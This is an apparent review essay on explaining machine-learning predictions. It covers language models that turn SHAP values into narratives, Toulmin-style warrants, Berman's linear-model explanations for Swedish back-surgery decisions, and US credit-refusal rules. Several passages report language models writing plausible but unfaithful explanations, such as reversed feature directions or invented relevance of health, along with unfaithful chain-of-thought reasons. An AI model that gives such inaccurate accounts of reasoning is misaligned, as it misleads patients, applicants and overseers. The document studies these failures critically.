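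They tested the system with 80 people in the UK. Participants entered values for a loan application or a diabetes risk assessment, received a prediction from a random forest and discussed that prediction with the system. Some participants got a model trained on correct records, and others got one trained on the same records with every label flipped, so that good borrowers counted as bad ones. The researchers expected outside knowledge to expose the flipped model.

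The opposite happened in the credit scenario. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement with the flipped model's decisions was 3.30 in the 27 dialogues without outside knowledge and 4.15 in the 13 dialogues in which users requested it. This was the only difference in agreement or plausibility that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence is thin because only 13 dialogues included the knowledge, and participants chose whether to request it, so those who did may have been more receptive to begin with. For the flipped diabetes model, the two averages were nearly equal, at 3.13 and 3.12.

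The credit result is still worrying, because a model trained on flipped labels has presumably learned roughly the reverse of what lenders believe. An argument about why savings reassure a lender would then be false of this model, even if it is true of the world. Yet people who read such arguments agreed with the model more. Participants also requested counterfactuals in 36% of dialogues when outside knowledge was available, compared with 71% when it was not. The design partly explains this difference, since the system offered a counterfactual whenever it had no outside knowledge to offer, but users still saw fewer statements that were true of the model.

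A more careful system would say where each claim comes from. It could say that the model gave this applicant a better score for a shorter loan, then state separately that lenders usually justify such a preference by the risk of default. The user could then accept the second statement without attributing it to the model.

### Assumptions that users can reject

In *Explaining predictions with enthymematic counterfactuals*, Berman, Breitholtz and colleagues (2022) propose a different use for world knowledge. Counterfactuals rest on unstated assumptions about what a person can change, and their system would let the user dispute those assumptions.

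In their example, a bank's system refuses a loan, and the applicant asks why. The system replies that he would have received it with an income above €2,500 and a more qualified job. He answers that he can't easily get a better job, so the system searches again and finds that an income above €3,000 in his present type of job would be enough. He can't reach that income either. No remaining counterfactual satisfies both his constraints and the system's assumption that people cannot become younger. The system then states this assumption, sets it aside, and tells him that he would get the loan if he were five years younger. The applicant finds this useful because his partner might be eligible.

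The assumptions in this dialogue are claims about the applicant's life. They determine which counterfactual he hears, but whether that counterfactual is correct depends on the model's output. Outside knowledge therefore can't distort the account of the model, though it can when a system uses such knowledge to justify a prediction. However, the applicant doesn't get a general rule. He may assume that younger applicants always do better, and the dialogue gives him no way to test this. Berman and colleagues presented the proposal as a sketch and left its formalisation, a prototype and an evaluation for later work.

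### Narratives written by language models

The templates in the epilepsy study by Liedeker and colleagues omitted the rule behind "because". A language model can easily supply one. Several research groups now use language models to turn SHAP tables into short narratives, and some do the same with counterfactuals. Lay readers tend to prefer the narratives to charts.

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, gave language models the four most important rows of a SHAP table and asked for a story of about ten sentences, with short suggestions for why each feature could have contributed as it did. One narrative explains a prediction that a football team will win the Man of the Match award. It states that the team's two goals raised its chances, which it calls logical because scoring is a key factor in a team's performance. The goals and their positive contribution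 come from the table, but the language model supplied the reason from its general knowledge of football.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call such a reason an assumption, which in Toulmin's terms is the warrant. They treat it separately from faithfulness, which they define as agreement with the table on each feature's rank, sign and value. A narrative can therefore be completely faithful in this sense and still attribute a false rule to the model.

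To judge the assumptions, they tried perplexity, a measure of how surprising a sentence is to a language model:

PPL = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(−1/N)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the language model assigns to the i-th word or word fragment, given the ones before it. With one small model, "Exercise is unhealthy" had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". He and Martens (2026) report in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* that perplexity was a poor guide to assumptions in a full narrative. Even if it worked perfectly, it wouldn't test faithfulness. If a network had learned from odd records that exercise predicts poor health, the faithful warrant would be the one with higher perplexity.

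He and Martens built a system that corrects its own narratives. One language model writes the text, a second extracts the rank, sign and value of each feature, and a simple program compares them with the SHAP table. The first model then revises the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of unfaithful narratives fell by 90% after three rounds. This is a large reduction in copying errors, but the comparison covers only what is in the table, so it would miss a false warrant.

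### How often the added reasons are wrong

The most detailed figures come from Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. They had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions, 100 from each of four datasets, all based on random forest predictions. Every prompt contained the person's features, the averages or distributions among accepted people, and the three largest SHAP values. The table shows how often the narratives correctly stated whether a feature had counted for or against the person.

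| Language model | German credit | Saudi employees | School students | Law school | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 99.3% | 97.7% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% | 98.0% | 91.7% | 95.3% | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large | 81.0% | 92.3% | 88.0% | 97.3% | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8% | 71.7% | 72.1% | 92.8% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% | 64.0% | 71.0% | 89.2% | 71.2% |

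In 86% of the errors, the narrative cited a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them. Van den Bulck and colleagues call the typical error a "plausible falsehood". Among the Saudi employees, for instance, having one to five years of work experience was favourable in every case. GPT-4o mini's narratives reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". This is a sensible rule about employees, but the narratives followed it instead of the evidence about the model being explained. Because more women than men in the sample had so little experience, the narratives got the direction of the most important feature right for 70% of the men but only 37% of the women.

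The language model seems to give other reasons because it has to justify a decision that the table doesn't support. The researchers assigned students to remedial classes if their predicted risk of failing was above 10%, and in a third of these cases all three top features pointed towards passing. Both Mistral models then presented strengths as weaknesses, telling students who had never failed a class that their record showed past challenges. A correct narrative would have had to explain that the threshold was low.

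The students' health is the clearest example of a reason that the attribution does not contain. The prompt stated that the predictive model had not used health, but GPT-4o mini still mentioned it in 27.9% of the narratives for students in poor health, against 1.8% for the others. Nearly half of these mentions included a claim that health affected the outcome, so the language model invented the relevance of the datum as well as the warrant.

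The researchers used another language model to extract the statements they scored. They checked 100 of its extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct, so the large differences between models are probably real. The two most expensive models were the most faithful, which suggests that better language models will remove most errors of this kind. They won't necessarily remove the false warrants, because the scores don't cover them. In a narrative by Claude Sonnet 4.6, an applicant reads that his 48-month loan is "dramatically longer" than the average of around 18 months among approved applicants. The figures and the direction are correct. But he will conclude that a shorter loan would have helped, as the readers of Cinà's display would, and nobody has tested this by running the random forest with a 36-month loan.

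There is also evidence that language models use the information they receive. *DISSOLVR* (2026) describes a system that predicts how well chemical compounds dissolve and has a language model explain the predictions from SHAP values, decision paths and interactions between features. As a test, the researchers replaced the trained predictor with a randomly initialised one and kept the same prompt template. Across 30 cases, the two sets of explanations agreed very little. The text therefore depended on the supplied evidence, which answers the objection that the language model ignores the predictor and writes generic chemistry. The test doesn't show that the chemical reasons were faithful, since a random predictor has learned no chemistry and any chemical rule that an explanation attributes to it must be false.

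### The case for world knowledge

Marginean and Groza (2026), in *From ML Predictions to Informed Diagnostic Assistance Using the Toulmin Model*, build a full Toulmin argument around a diagnosis from a retinal image and show the doctor every part of it. One model makes the diagnosis, which is the claim. A second model extracts biomarkers, measurable signs of disease, from the image, which are the data. An agent based on MedGemma, a medical language model, analyses the warrant that links the biomarkers to the diagnosis. The qualifier depends on how well the biomarker and warrant models perform overall, and comparisons with similar images provide a rebuttal.

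The data and the warrant come from models other than the one that made the diagnosis. If the diagnostic model had responded to a mark left by the camera, the biomarker model might still find real signs of disease, and MedGemma might correctly explain what they mean. The argument would then be sound, but a doctor who took it as an account of how the diagnostic model reached its diagnosis would be misled. Marginean and Groza present their approach as an alternative to the usual explanation methods, and on those terms this is not a defect, because a good medical argument helps the doctor decide whether the patient is ill however the diagnostic model works.

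The same is true of the back surgeon. If published studies show that patients with mild pain do well after this operation, she has a reason to expect a good result for our patient, and she can defend that reason to a colleague. Such a rule about the world may well be more useful for her decision than a faithful warrant, because a rule can be true of the model, as the re-arrest anchor was, without being a good reason to believe the prediction.

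But the argument has to be able to fail. A language model that finds a medical justification for every diagnosis doesn't help the doctor spot the wrong ones. Developers could test for this by giving the system diagnoses they know are false, much as Feustel and her co-authors did with flipped labels, and counting how often it reports that the signs do not support the diagnosis.

World knowledge is also most useful when the user can compare it with a faithful account of the model. In the German credit data, a "critical" credit history counted in applicants' favour, and so did having no savings or unknown savings. A loan officer who learned this would want to know whether the records were wrong. GPT-4o mini described such features as unfavourable every time, which made the narratives more sensible but hid the conflict from the reader.

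### Language models that explain their own predictions

A language model can also make the prediction itself and state its reasons, either after the answer or before it as a "chain of thought". *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such reasons are questionably faithful because the model generates them by the same process as the answer, without access to information about how that process works. Testing their faithfulness is also difficult because the output can vary between runs and asking for an explanation can make the answers worse. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures which concepts in a question most affect the model's answer and checks whether the explanation mentions them. It found plausible but unfaithful explanations in tests of three language models on two sets of questions. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) had language models assess the quality of teaching from classroom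 transcripts and rank the sentences that mattered. It compared these rankings with SHAP attributions from smaller trained models by deleting the top-ranked sentences and measuring how the score changed. In medicine, *From Answers to Arguments* (2026) trains a language model to set out its diagnoses in Toulmin's terms, with a warrant that describes the disease process linking the findings to the diagnosis. The paper rates each warrant from 1 to 5 for how plausible the mechanism is, but this rating doesn't measure whether the warrant played any part in the model's diagnosis.

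## Warrants extracted from linear models (2024–2026)

A language model can give the surgeon a sensible rule, but she cannot tell whether the prediction depended on it. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin advised avoiding this problem by using a model that people can read. Logistic regression, which statisticians have relied on for decades, is one such model. Its coefficients already contain its rules, but a number like "−0.15" does little to explain a prediction to a patient. Between 2024 and 2026, Berman worked out how to turn these numbers into the kind of arguments people give each other.

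### A chatbot that guesses personality

Berman's 2024 prototype, MindTone, is a browser game in which players guess from someone's listening habits whether that person is extraverted or introverted. A chatbot advises them, using a logistic regression model trained on audio features and personality traits. Berman describes the model as a weighted sum:

ŷ = β₀ + Σ βᵢXᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the person's value for feature i, βᵢ is the feature's learned coefficient, and β₀ is a starting value. Every feature is scaled so that its average is 0. A person with a positive total is classified as extraverted, and one with a negative total as introverted.

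If the coefficient for energy is −0.4 and a listener's energy value is 1.2, the contribution is −0.48, which counts towards introversion. The positive value gives the datum "the person likes high-energy music", and the negative coefficient gives the warrant that people who like such music are more likely to be introverted. The size of the contribution, 0.48, determines how early the chatbot mentions this argument.

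In a sample conversation, the chatbot claims that a person is introverted and, when the player asks why, cites the person's high-energy music. The player doesn't follow, so the chatbot adds the warrant. When the player asks how it knows that the person likes such music, it answers that the person's tracks have a higher average energy score than music in general. GPT-4 translates the player's questions into a formal language, but fixed templates produce the answers, so GPT-4 can't invent a reason.

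Berman expected warrants to help in two ways. A player might reject the rule as implausible, or accept it in general but decide that it doesn't fit this listener's kind of high-energy music. He acknowledged that he had no data showing that either happens.

### Adjectives that carry a rule

The next version, in *From Interpretability to Clinically Relevant Linguistic Explanations* (Berman, Gregoromichelaki and Parai, 2025), dealt with back surgery. The paper began with four medical dialogues, 88 utterances in all. Speakers supported each claim with at most three facts and rarely stated the warrant, but their choice of words usually hinted at it. One doctor called a patient's oxygen level "a bit lower than one would expect", which suggests a rule about low oxygen that a bare percentage would not. Four dialogues are too few to establish how doctors generally talk, but they show how a short explanation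 can still indicate a direction.

The method applies to generalised linear models, which pass the weighted sum through a monotonic function:

E[Y | X] = g⁻¹(β₀ + Σ βᵢXᵢ)

The left side is the expected outcome for a patient with features X. In logistic regression, g⁻¹(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. To explain why a prediction is higher or lower than for some reference patient R, Berman rewrites the same equation:

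E[Y | X] = g⁻¹(β₀ + Σ βᵢRᵢ + Σ βᵢ(Xᵢ − Rᵢ))

The first two terms inside the brackets belong to the reference patient, and βᵢ(Xᵢ − Rᵢ) is the contribution of feature i. If R is the average patient, this contribution equals the SHAP value for a linear model with independent features. The method adds the wording. Back pain below Rᵢ becomes "relatively mild back pain", and back pain above it becomes "relatively severe back pain". A value of 0 becomes "no back pain", because "relatively mild" would suggest that the patient has some. The warrant comes from the sign of βᵢ. If βᵢ is negative, less back pain means a higher calculated probability.

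Suppose the coefficient is −0.15 per point of pain, and the average patient has a back pain of 6 and a 61% probability of being satisfied. Our patient has a back pain of 4 but is otherwise the same as the average patient, so his probability is 68%. Berman considers a second reference point, a patient in ideal circumstances for surgery with a back pain of 1. If this patient is also otherwise the same, the probability is 77%.

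| Reference patient | Contribution of our patient's back pain | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average, back pain 6 | −0.15 × (4 − 6) = +0.30 | Relatively mild back pain counts in his favour |
| Ideal, back pain 1 | −0.15 × (4 − 1) = −0.45 | Relatively severe back pain counts against him |

When an engineer recoded the features of an argument graph, "his back pain is 4" changed from a support into an attack, and the reader couldn't see why. Here the adjective changes along with the sign, so the sentences before and after recoding point to the same rule. The display still has to name the reference patient. Otherwise, someone with a pain of 4 out of 10 might think he was being compared with the average and be puzzled to read that his pain is relatively severe.

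### The proof

Suppose the screen lists "relatively mild back pain" as a reason to expect satisfaction. A reader will naturally infer that the patient has less pain than the reference patient, and that the model gives higher probabilities to patients with less pain. Both inferences must be true:

1. The program writes "mild" only if Xᵢ < Rᵢ, so Xᵢ − Rᵢ is negative.
2. It lists the fact as a positive factor only if βᵢ(Xᵢ − Rᵢ) > 0.
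3. The coefficient βᵢ must therefore be negative, and since g⁻¹ rises with its input, the predicted probability falls as pain rises.

The proof does not use the values of the other features, so the rule holds for every patient the model could assess, which is the generality Hitchcock required of a warrant. The inference also works in reverse. If the program supports the prediction with only the warrant, the reader will infer that this patient's pain is relatively mild, because with a negative βᵢ the contribution can be positive only if the pain is relatively mild.

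In the University of Gothenburg's *How AI can become more transparent and reliable*, published before his thesis defence on 4 June 2026, Berman claims that his explanations "genuinely reflect how the system arrived at its conclusions". The proof supports this claim for the direction of each numerical feature's effect, but it doesn't cover what readers infer about the size of the effect or about real patients.

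The proof also assumes that readers expect a monotonic relation, as Ducrot suggested. A surgeon might not expect this over the whole scale, since a patient with almost no pain has little to gain from an operation. Berman points out that the surgeon won't be misled, because a rule that holds for every level of pain also holds for the levels she has in mind.

### Averages and single cases

The argument also works for a nonlinear model if the score moves in only one direction as the feature rises and the program compares the patient with a single reference case. If the program uses an average prediction for the comparison instead, the argument can fail even when the score moves in only one direction.

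Suppose a new step model gives a score of 0.85 for back pain of 0 to 3, and 0.3 for 4 and above. Unlike the earlier step model, it never gives a higher score for more pain. If all eleven pain levels are equally common, the average back pain is 5 and the average score is 0.5. Our patient's pain is 4, which is below average, and he scores 0.3, so his SHAP contribution is −0.2. A program that combined these facts would report that his relatively mild back pain counts against him, and the surgeon would wrongly conclude that the model gives higher scores to patients with more pain.

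Now compare him with one patient whose back pain is 5. That patient also scores 0.3, so the contribution is 0 and the program has nothing to report. Against a patient with a back pain of 1, the contribution is 0.3 − 0.85 = −0.55, and the program correctly reports that his relatively severe pain counts against him. In general, if f never rises with pain and x < r, then

f(x) − f(r) ≥ 0

so milder pain can't appear as a reason against satisfaction. This remains true if back pain interacts with other features, as long as more pain never raises the score for any patient. SHAP's average over feature orders is then an average of such differences, each with the other features held fixed, and none of them is negative. SHAP is therefore safe for a monotonic model if its background population is one patient. With a background of many patients, as in its normal use, it is not.

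Linear models don't have this problem because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum for the average patient. The program therefore gets the same contribution whether it uses the average output or the average patient, at least before it applies g⁻¹.

### Twelve models of back surgery

Swedish spine clinics use the program Dialogue Support in consultations of about 20 minutes, in which doctor and patient decide whether the patient should have surgery. For each of four diagnoses, it predicts whether the patient will be satisfied a year after surgery, how their pain will compare with before, and how long they will stay in hospital. Berman and colleagues built a version that explains these predictions for the individual patient. It has twelve generalised linear models, one for each combination of diagnosis and outcome, trained on data from Swespine, the national registry.

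They kept the models short by removing features as long as performance stayed within a set tolerance. Where possible, they entered ordered answers as numbers, since an ordered scale allows phrases such as "can walk relatively far". This reduced performance little for walking distance and similar questions with up to five possible answers. Across the twelve models, only one of 33 such features had to be split into separate categories.

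The screen starts from the average patient and shows up to three positive and three negative factors as steps towards this patient's probability. In one example, the average patient has a 61% probability of a successful outcome and the patient being assessed has 70%. Relatively low disability counts in his favour, and other illnesses count against him. Contributions add up before g⁻¹ is applied, but the chart shows probabilities, so the step lengths are only approximate and have no numerical scale.

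The warrants are behind a button labelled "More information", together with the sample size and a description of the training data, which serve as backing. These are some of the warrants for patients with spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal, where the outcome is pain after a year:

| Feature | What raises the calculated probability of success | Stated maximum difference |
|---|---|---|
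| Disability | Lower disability | 33 percentage points |
| Leg pain duration | Shorter duration | 19 points |
| Previous spine surgery | None | 14 points |
| Back pain | Less pain | 13 points |
| Other illnesses | None | 8 points |
| Type of clinic | Private highest, university hospital lowest | 7 points |

The directions in this table are exact, but the sizes need careful interpretation. Berman and colleagues calculate them from the coefficient and the steepest slope of g⁻¹, which is 1/4 for logistic regression and about 0.40 for the pain models. The program measures numerical features in standard deviations. If the stated figure is the coefficient times the slope, one standard deviation of back pain can change the probability by at most 13 percentage points. The difference in probability between no pain and the worst pain could then be much larger than the stated "up to 13 percentage points".

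The most common positive factor was treatment in a private clinic, which was among the top three for 46% of patients, counted across all the models. This is true of the models, but a patient might conclude from it that he should change clinics. Private clinics may simply operate on healthier people. The common positive factors also include both "has university education" and "no university education". Only one of these can be positive within a single model, so the models must disagree about education, and a warrant from one model doesn't carry over to another.

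The models predict satisfaction only modestly well, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.69. If we pick one satisfied and one dissatisfied patient at random, the model gives the satisfied one the higher probability about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. The surgeon's warrant is therefore faithful to the model but supports the claim only weakly, so she should qualify the claim.

### Four surgeons try it

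Five orthopaedic surgeons who had used the existing program were invited to a design workshop. Three came, and a fourth tried the prototype alone and sent comments by email. One participant belonged to the research team, but not to the group that built the prototype or organised the workshop. Each surgeon saw a randomly generated patient and wrote a short explanation of why the computer had given the probability it did.

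Only one surgeon's answer is on record. He told the imaginary patient that the probability of being satisfied was 76%, 10% worse than average, and gave long-lasting back pain, other diseases and age as the reasons. This matched the screen. He said "you have had back pain for a long time", which conveyed the direction as well as the fact. He mentioned age without an adjective, presumably because the patient would know whether he was old.

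In another comment, a surgeon drew on medical experience to question the warrant that satisfaction changes with age along a straight line, asking whether it follows a curve instead. Berman later fitted a curved model to the data and found that satisfaction peaked at around age 35 and was very slightly lower at younger ages. The surgeon was right, but adding the curve made almost no difference to the predictions.

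Two participants were unsure how to tell a patient where the prediction came from. One suggested saying that it was based on patients who had answered the questionnaire similarly. That describes a program that looks up similar cases, whereas a generalised linear model learns its coefficients from everyone with the diagnosis. Berman and colleagues added a note to explain this. The mistake shows that someone can read a warrant correctly and still misunderstand its backing.

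Berman and colleagues also took it as a good sign that nobody questioned the wording of the facts, but this is weak evidence with only four surgeons and one recorded answer. The workshop had no comparison group with a SHAP display, and nobody asked the surgeons to predict what the model would predict for a different patient, as Warren and colleagues did with their drivers. No patients took part, and no treatment decision depended on the program. The test shows that surgeons can use such explanations, but not that the explanations help them understand the model better or decide more wisely. Berman is running a follow-up study on real decisions.

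### "The model associates"

The chatbot in MindTone told players that people who like high-energy music are, statistically, more likely to be introverted. Berman now prefers statements about the model, such as "the model associates milder back pain with a higher expected probability of being ...", because the coefficients of correlated features can be misleading about the world. If severe pain and long-lasting pain usually occur together, and both go with dissatisfaction, the model may still learn a positive coefficient for duration. "Patients with long-lasting pain are more likely to be satisfied" would then be false, even though longer duration raises the model's predicted probability of satisfaction when the other features are held fixed.

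One surgeon at the workshop disliked the phrase "is estimated" and suggested "is calculated" or "results have previously shown". The second suggestion is unsafe because it describes patients rather than the model, so the warrants in the prototype now say "calculated".

However, the wording "the model associates" can still mislead when features are correlated. Suppose the weighted sum falls by 0.2 for each point of back pain and rises by 0.05 for each year of duration, and that patients who have been in pain for a year longer typically report one more point of pain. For typical patients, the sum then falls by 0.15 with each additional year. A surgeon who compares the predictions for real patients will find that longer duration goes with lower probabilities, even though the explanation associates it with higher ones. The explanation is true only if the other features are held fixed, and it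 should include this condition whenever features are strongly correlated.

### Categories, degrees and trees

The proof covers numerical features, and yes/no features pose little difficulty because a value such as "no other illnesses" has only one alternative. Clinic type has three values, so if the program lists "treated at a university hospital" as a negative factor, the patient can't tell whether a public clinic, a private clinic or either would have been better. Clinic type appears in seven of the twelve models, and Berman accepted this ambiguity because none of the other most predictive features had more than two categories. Readers who open the extra panel can resolve the ambiguity, because the explicit warrant ranks private clinics highest and university hospitals lowest.

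The division into low and high is also crude. When average back pain is 6, the program describes scores of 5 and 1 in the same words. Adding words for degree would lead readers to a new false inference. Suppose disability is half a standard deviation below average with a coefficient of −0.8, and leg pain duration is two standard deviations below average with a coefficient of −0.1. Disability then contributes +0.4 and duration +0.2. "Somewhat low disability" and "very short duration of leg pain" would describe the patient accurately, but most readers would think duration was the stronger reason.

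Decision trees are also human-readable, but each path through a tree yields its own warrant. Berman objects that a deep tree has so many paths that each warrant covers only a few patients.

Even a perfectly readable model, such as a small tree, can produce an irrelevant datum. In Berman's example, the tree follows the earlier rule and predicts satisfaction only for patients under 73 with a disability below 43. If disability is 43 or more, the tree still tests whether back pain is below 8, but predicts dissatisfaction either way. A program that lists the conditions along the path would attribute a patient's likely dissatisfaction to both his disability of 43 or more and his back pain below 8, although the back pain condition doesn't affect the prediction.

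### The price in accuracy

A generalised linear model can't represent a curve or an interaction unless someone adds it by hand, so it may predict less well than a black box. For medical data the loss is often small. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression for clinical prediction. On average, machine learning did no better in the comparisons with a low risk of bias, and did better only in those with a high risk.

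Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability for such data. But additive models can learn a curve for each feature, so this result doesn't show that Berman's linear models, which can only fit straight lines, are good enough.

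Black-box models have also improved. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables. It outperformed earlier methods by a wide margin on datasets with up to 10,000 rows. A comparison of linear and black-box models that omits TabPFN may therefore understate how much accuracy a hospital would lose by choosing a linear model.

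Berman reports no black box trained on the same back surgery records, so it is unknown whether the linear models sacrifice any accuracy. An AUC below 0.7 could mean that they miss important patterns, or that a questionnaire before surgery contains too little information about satisfaction a year later. A hospital should find out by training both kinds of model on the same patients before choosing between them.

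### Curves and constraints

Additive models, which Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s, replace each product βᵢXᵢ with a function fᵢ(Xᵢ) that the model learns from data. The contribution relative to a reference patient is then

fᵢ(Xᵢ) − fᵢ(Rᵢ)

If the developer forces each fᵢ to be monotonic, the three-line proof needs only a small change. If "relatively mild back pain" is a positive factor, then fᵢ never rises with pain and falls somewhere between the patient's pain level and the reference level. Because fᵢ may be flat elsewhere, the exact warrant would be "less pain never lowers the calculated probability".

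Without that constraint, the adjective can mislead readers again. If the curve for age peaks at 35 and the average patient is 60, a 20-year-old's "relatively young age" may count in his favour. A reader would infer that younger is always better, although the model would give him a higher score if he were 35. The program could name the peak, but the sentence would be longer. Berman leaves extending the method to such curves for future work.

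Developers can also impose monotonic constraints on black boxes. Common software for boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of hundreds of small trees, lets them require, for example, that the predicted risk of default never falls as the number of missed payments rises. The model may still contain interactions that nobody can follow, but the direction of that feature's effect is guaranteed. Günther and colleagues found this sort of prior assurance missing from most explanations. As with Swartout's rules, a person wrote the constraint before the program made any predictions.

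Such a warrant doesn't give the size of a feature's effect. In the earlier two-feature model, mild pain adds 0.3 to the score of a patient with long-standing pain and 0.5 to that of a patient with recent pain. Mild pain raises the score in both cases, but no single number describes both increases. Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, avoid this problem for credit scoring by combining monotonic constraints with an additive structure, and report that their model is as accurate as an ordinary neural network.

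### Reasons for refusing credit

Credit is an obvious place for such models, because US lenders must give reasons when they refuse an application. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, an official interpretation, requires a lender to disclose the principal reasons and to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It states that disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must name it even if the applicant can't see how it relates to credit.

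But the lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" in the notice instead of "too short a period of residence". In Toulmin's terms, the lender has to identify the right datum but may leave out both its value and the warrant. Berman's imaginary bank, which refuses applicants when the digits of their income add up to an odd number, could write "income" and apparently satisfy this part of the rules.

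Recent amendments have left these requirements in place. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists the main amendments the agency issued on 22 April 2026, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal. They removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral rule that disadvantaged a protected group, and changed the provisions on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes. They took effect on 21 July, according to the GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

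However, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) reports that the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents on 12 May 2025. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* notes that one was a circular on refusal notices for decisions made by complex algorithms. In it, the agency had warned lenders that using an opaque model did not excuse them from their duty to give specific reasons. The agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", and that duty rests on the regulation, which remains in force.

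A lender with a monotonic scoring model could safely go further than the law demands. One method the CFPB accepts is to pick the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose the points for length of residence never fall as residence gets longer, and an applicant has fewer points than average. Some other applicant must then have more points, and so must have lived longer at their address. "Too short a period of residence" is therefore true of the model, in the sense that a longer period would have earned more points. "Shorter than average" might be false, for the same reason that our patient's pain could be below average and still lower his score.

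The CFPB also accepts a comparison with applicants who only just passed, so the choice of reference point remains open. Suppose a refused applicant has 10 points for residence and 25 for existing debts. If all applicants average 30 and 35, he is 20 points short on residence and 10 on debts, so residence comes first. If those who just passed average 18 and 40, he is 8 points short on residence and 15 on debts, so debts come first. Both orders are faithful to the model. An applicant who wants to succeed next time would probably learn more from the second, since it compares him with people who got the loan.
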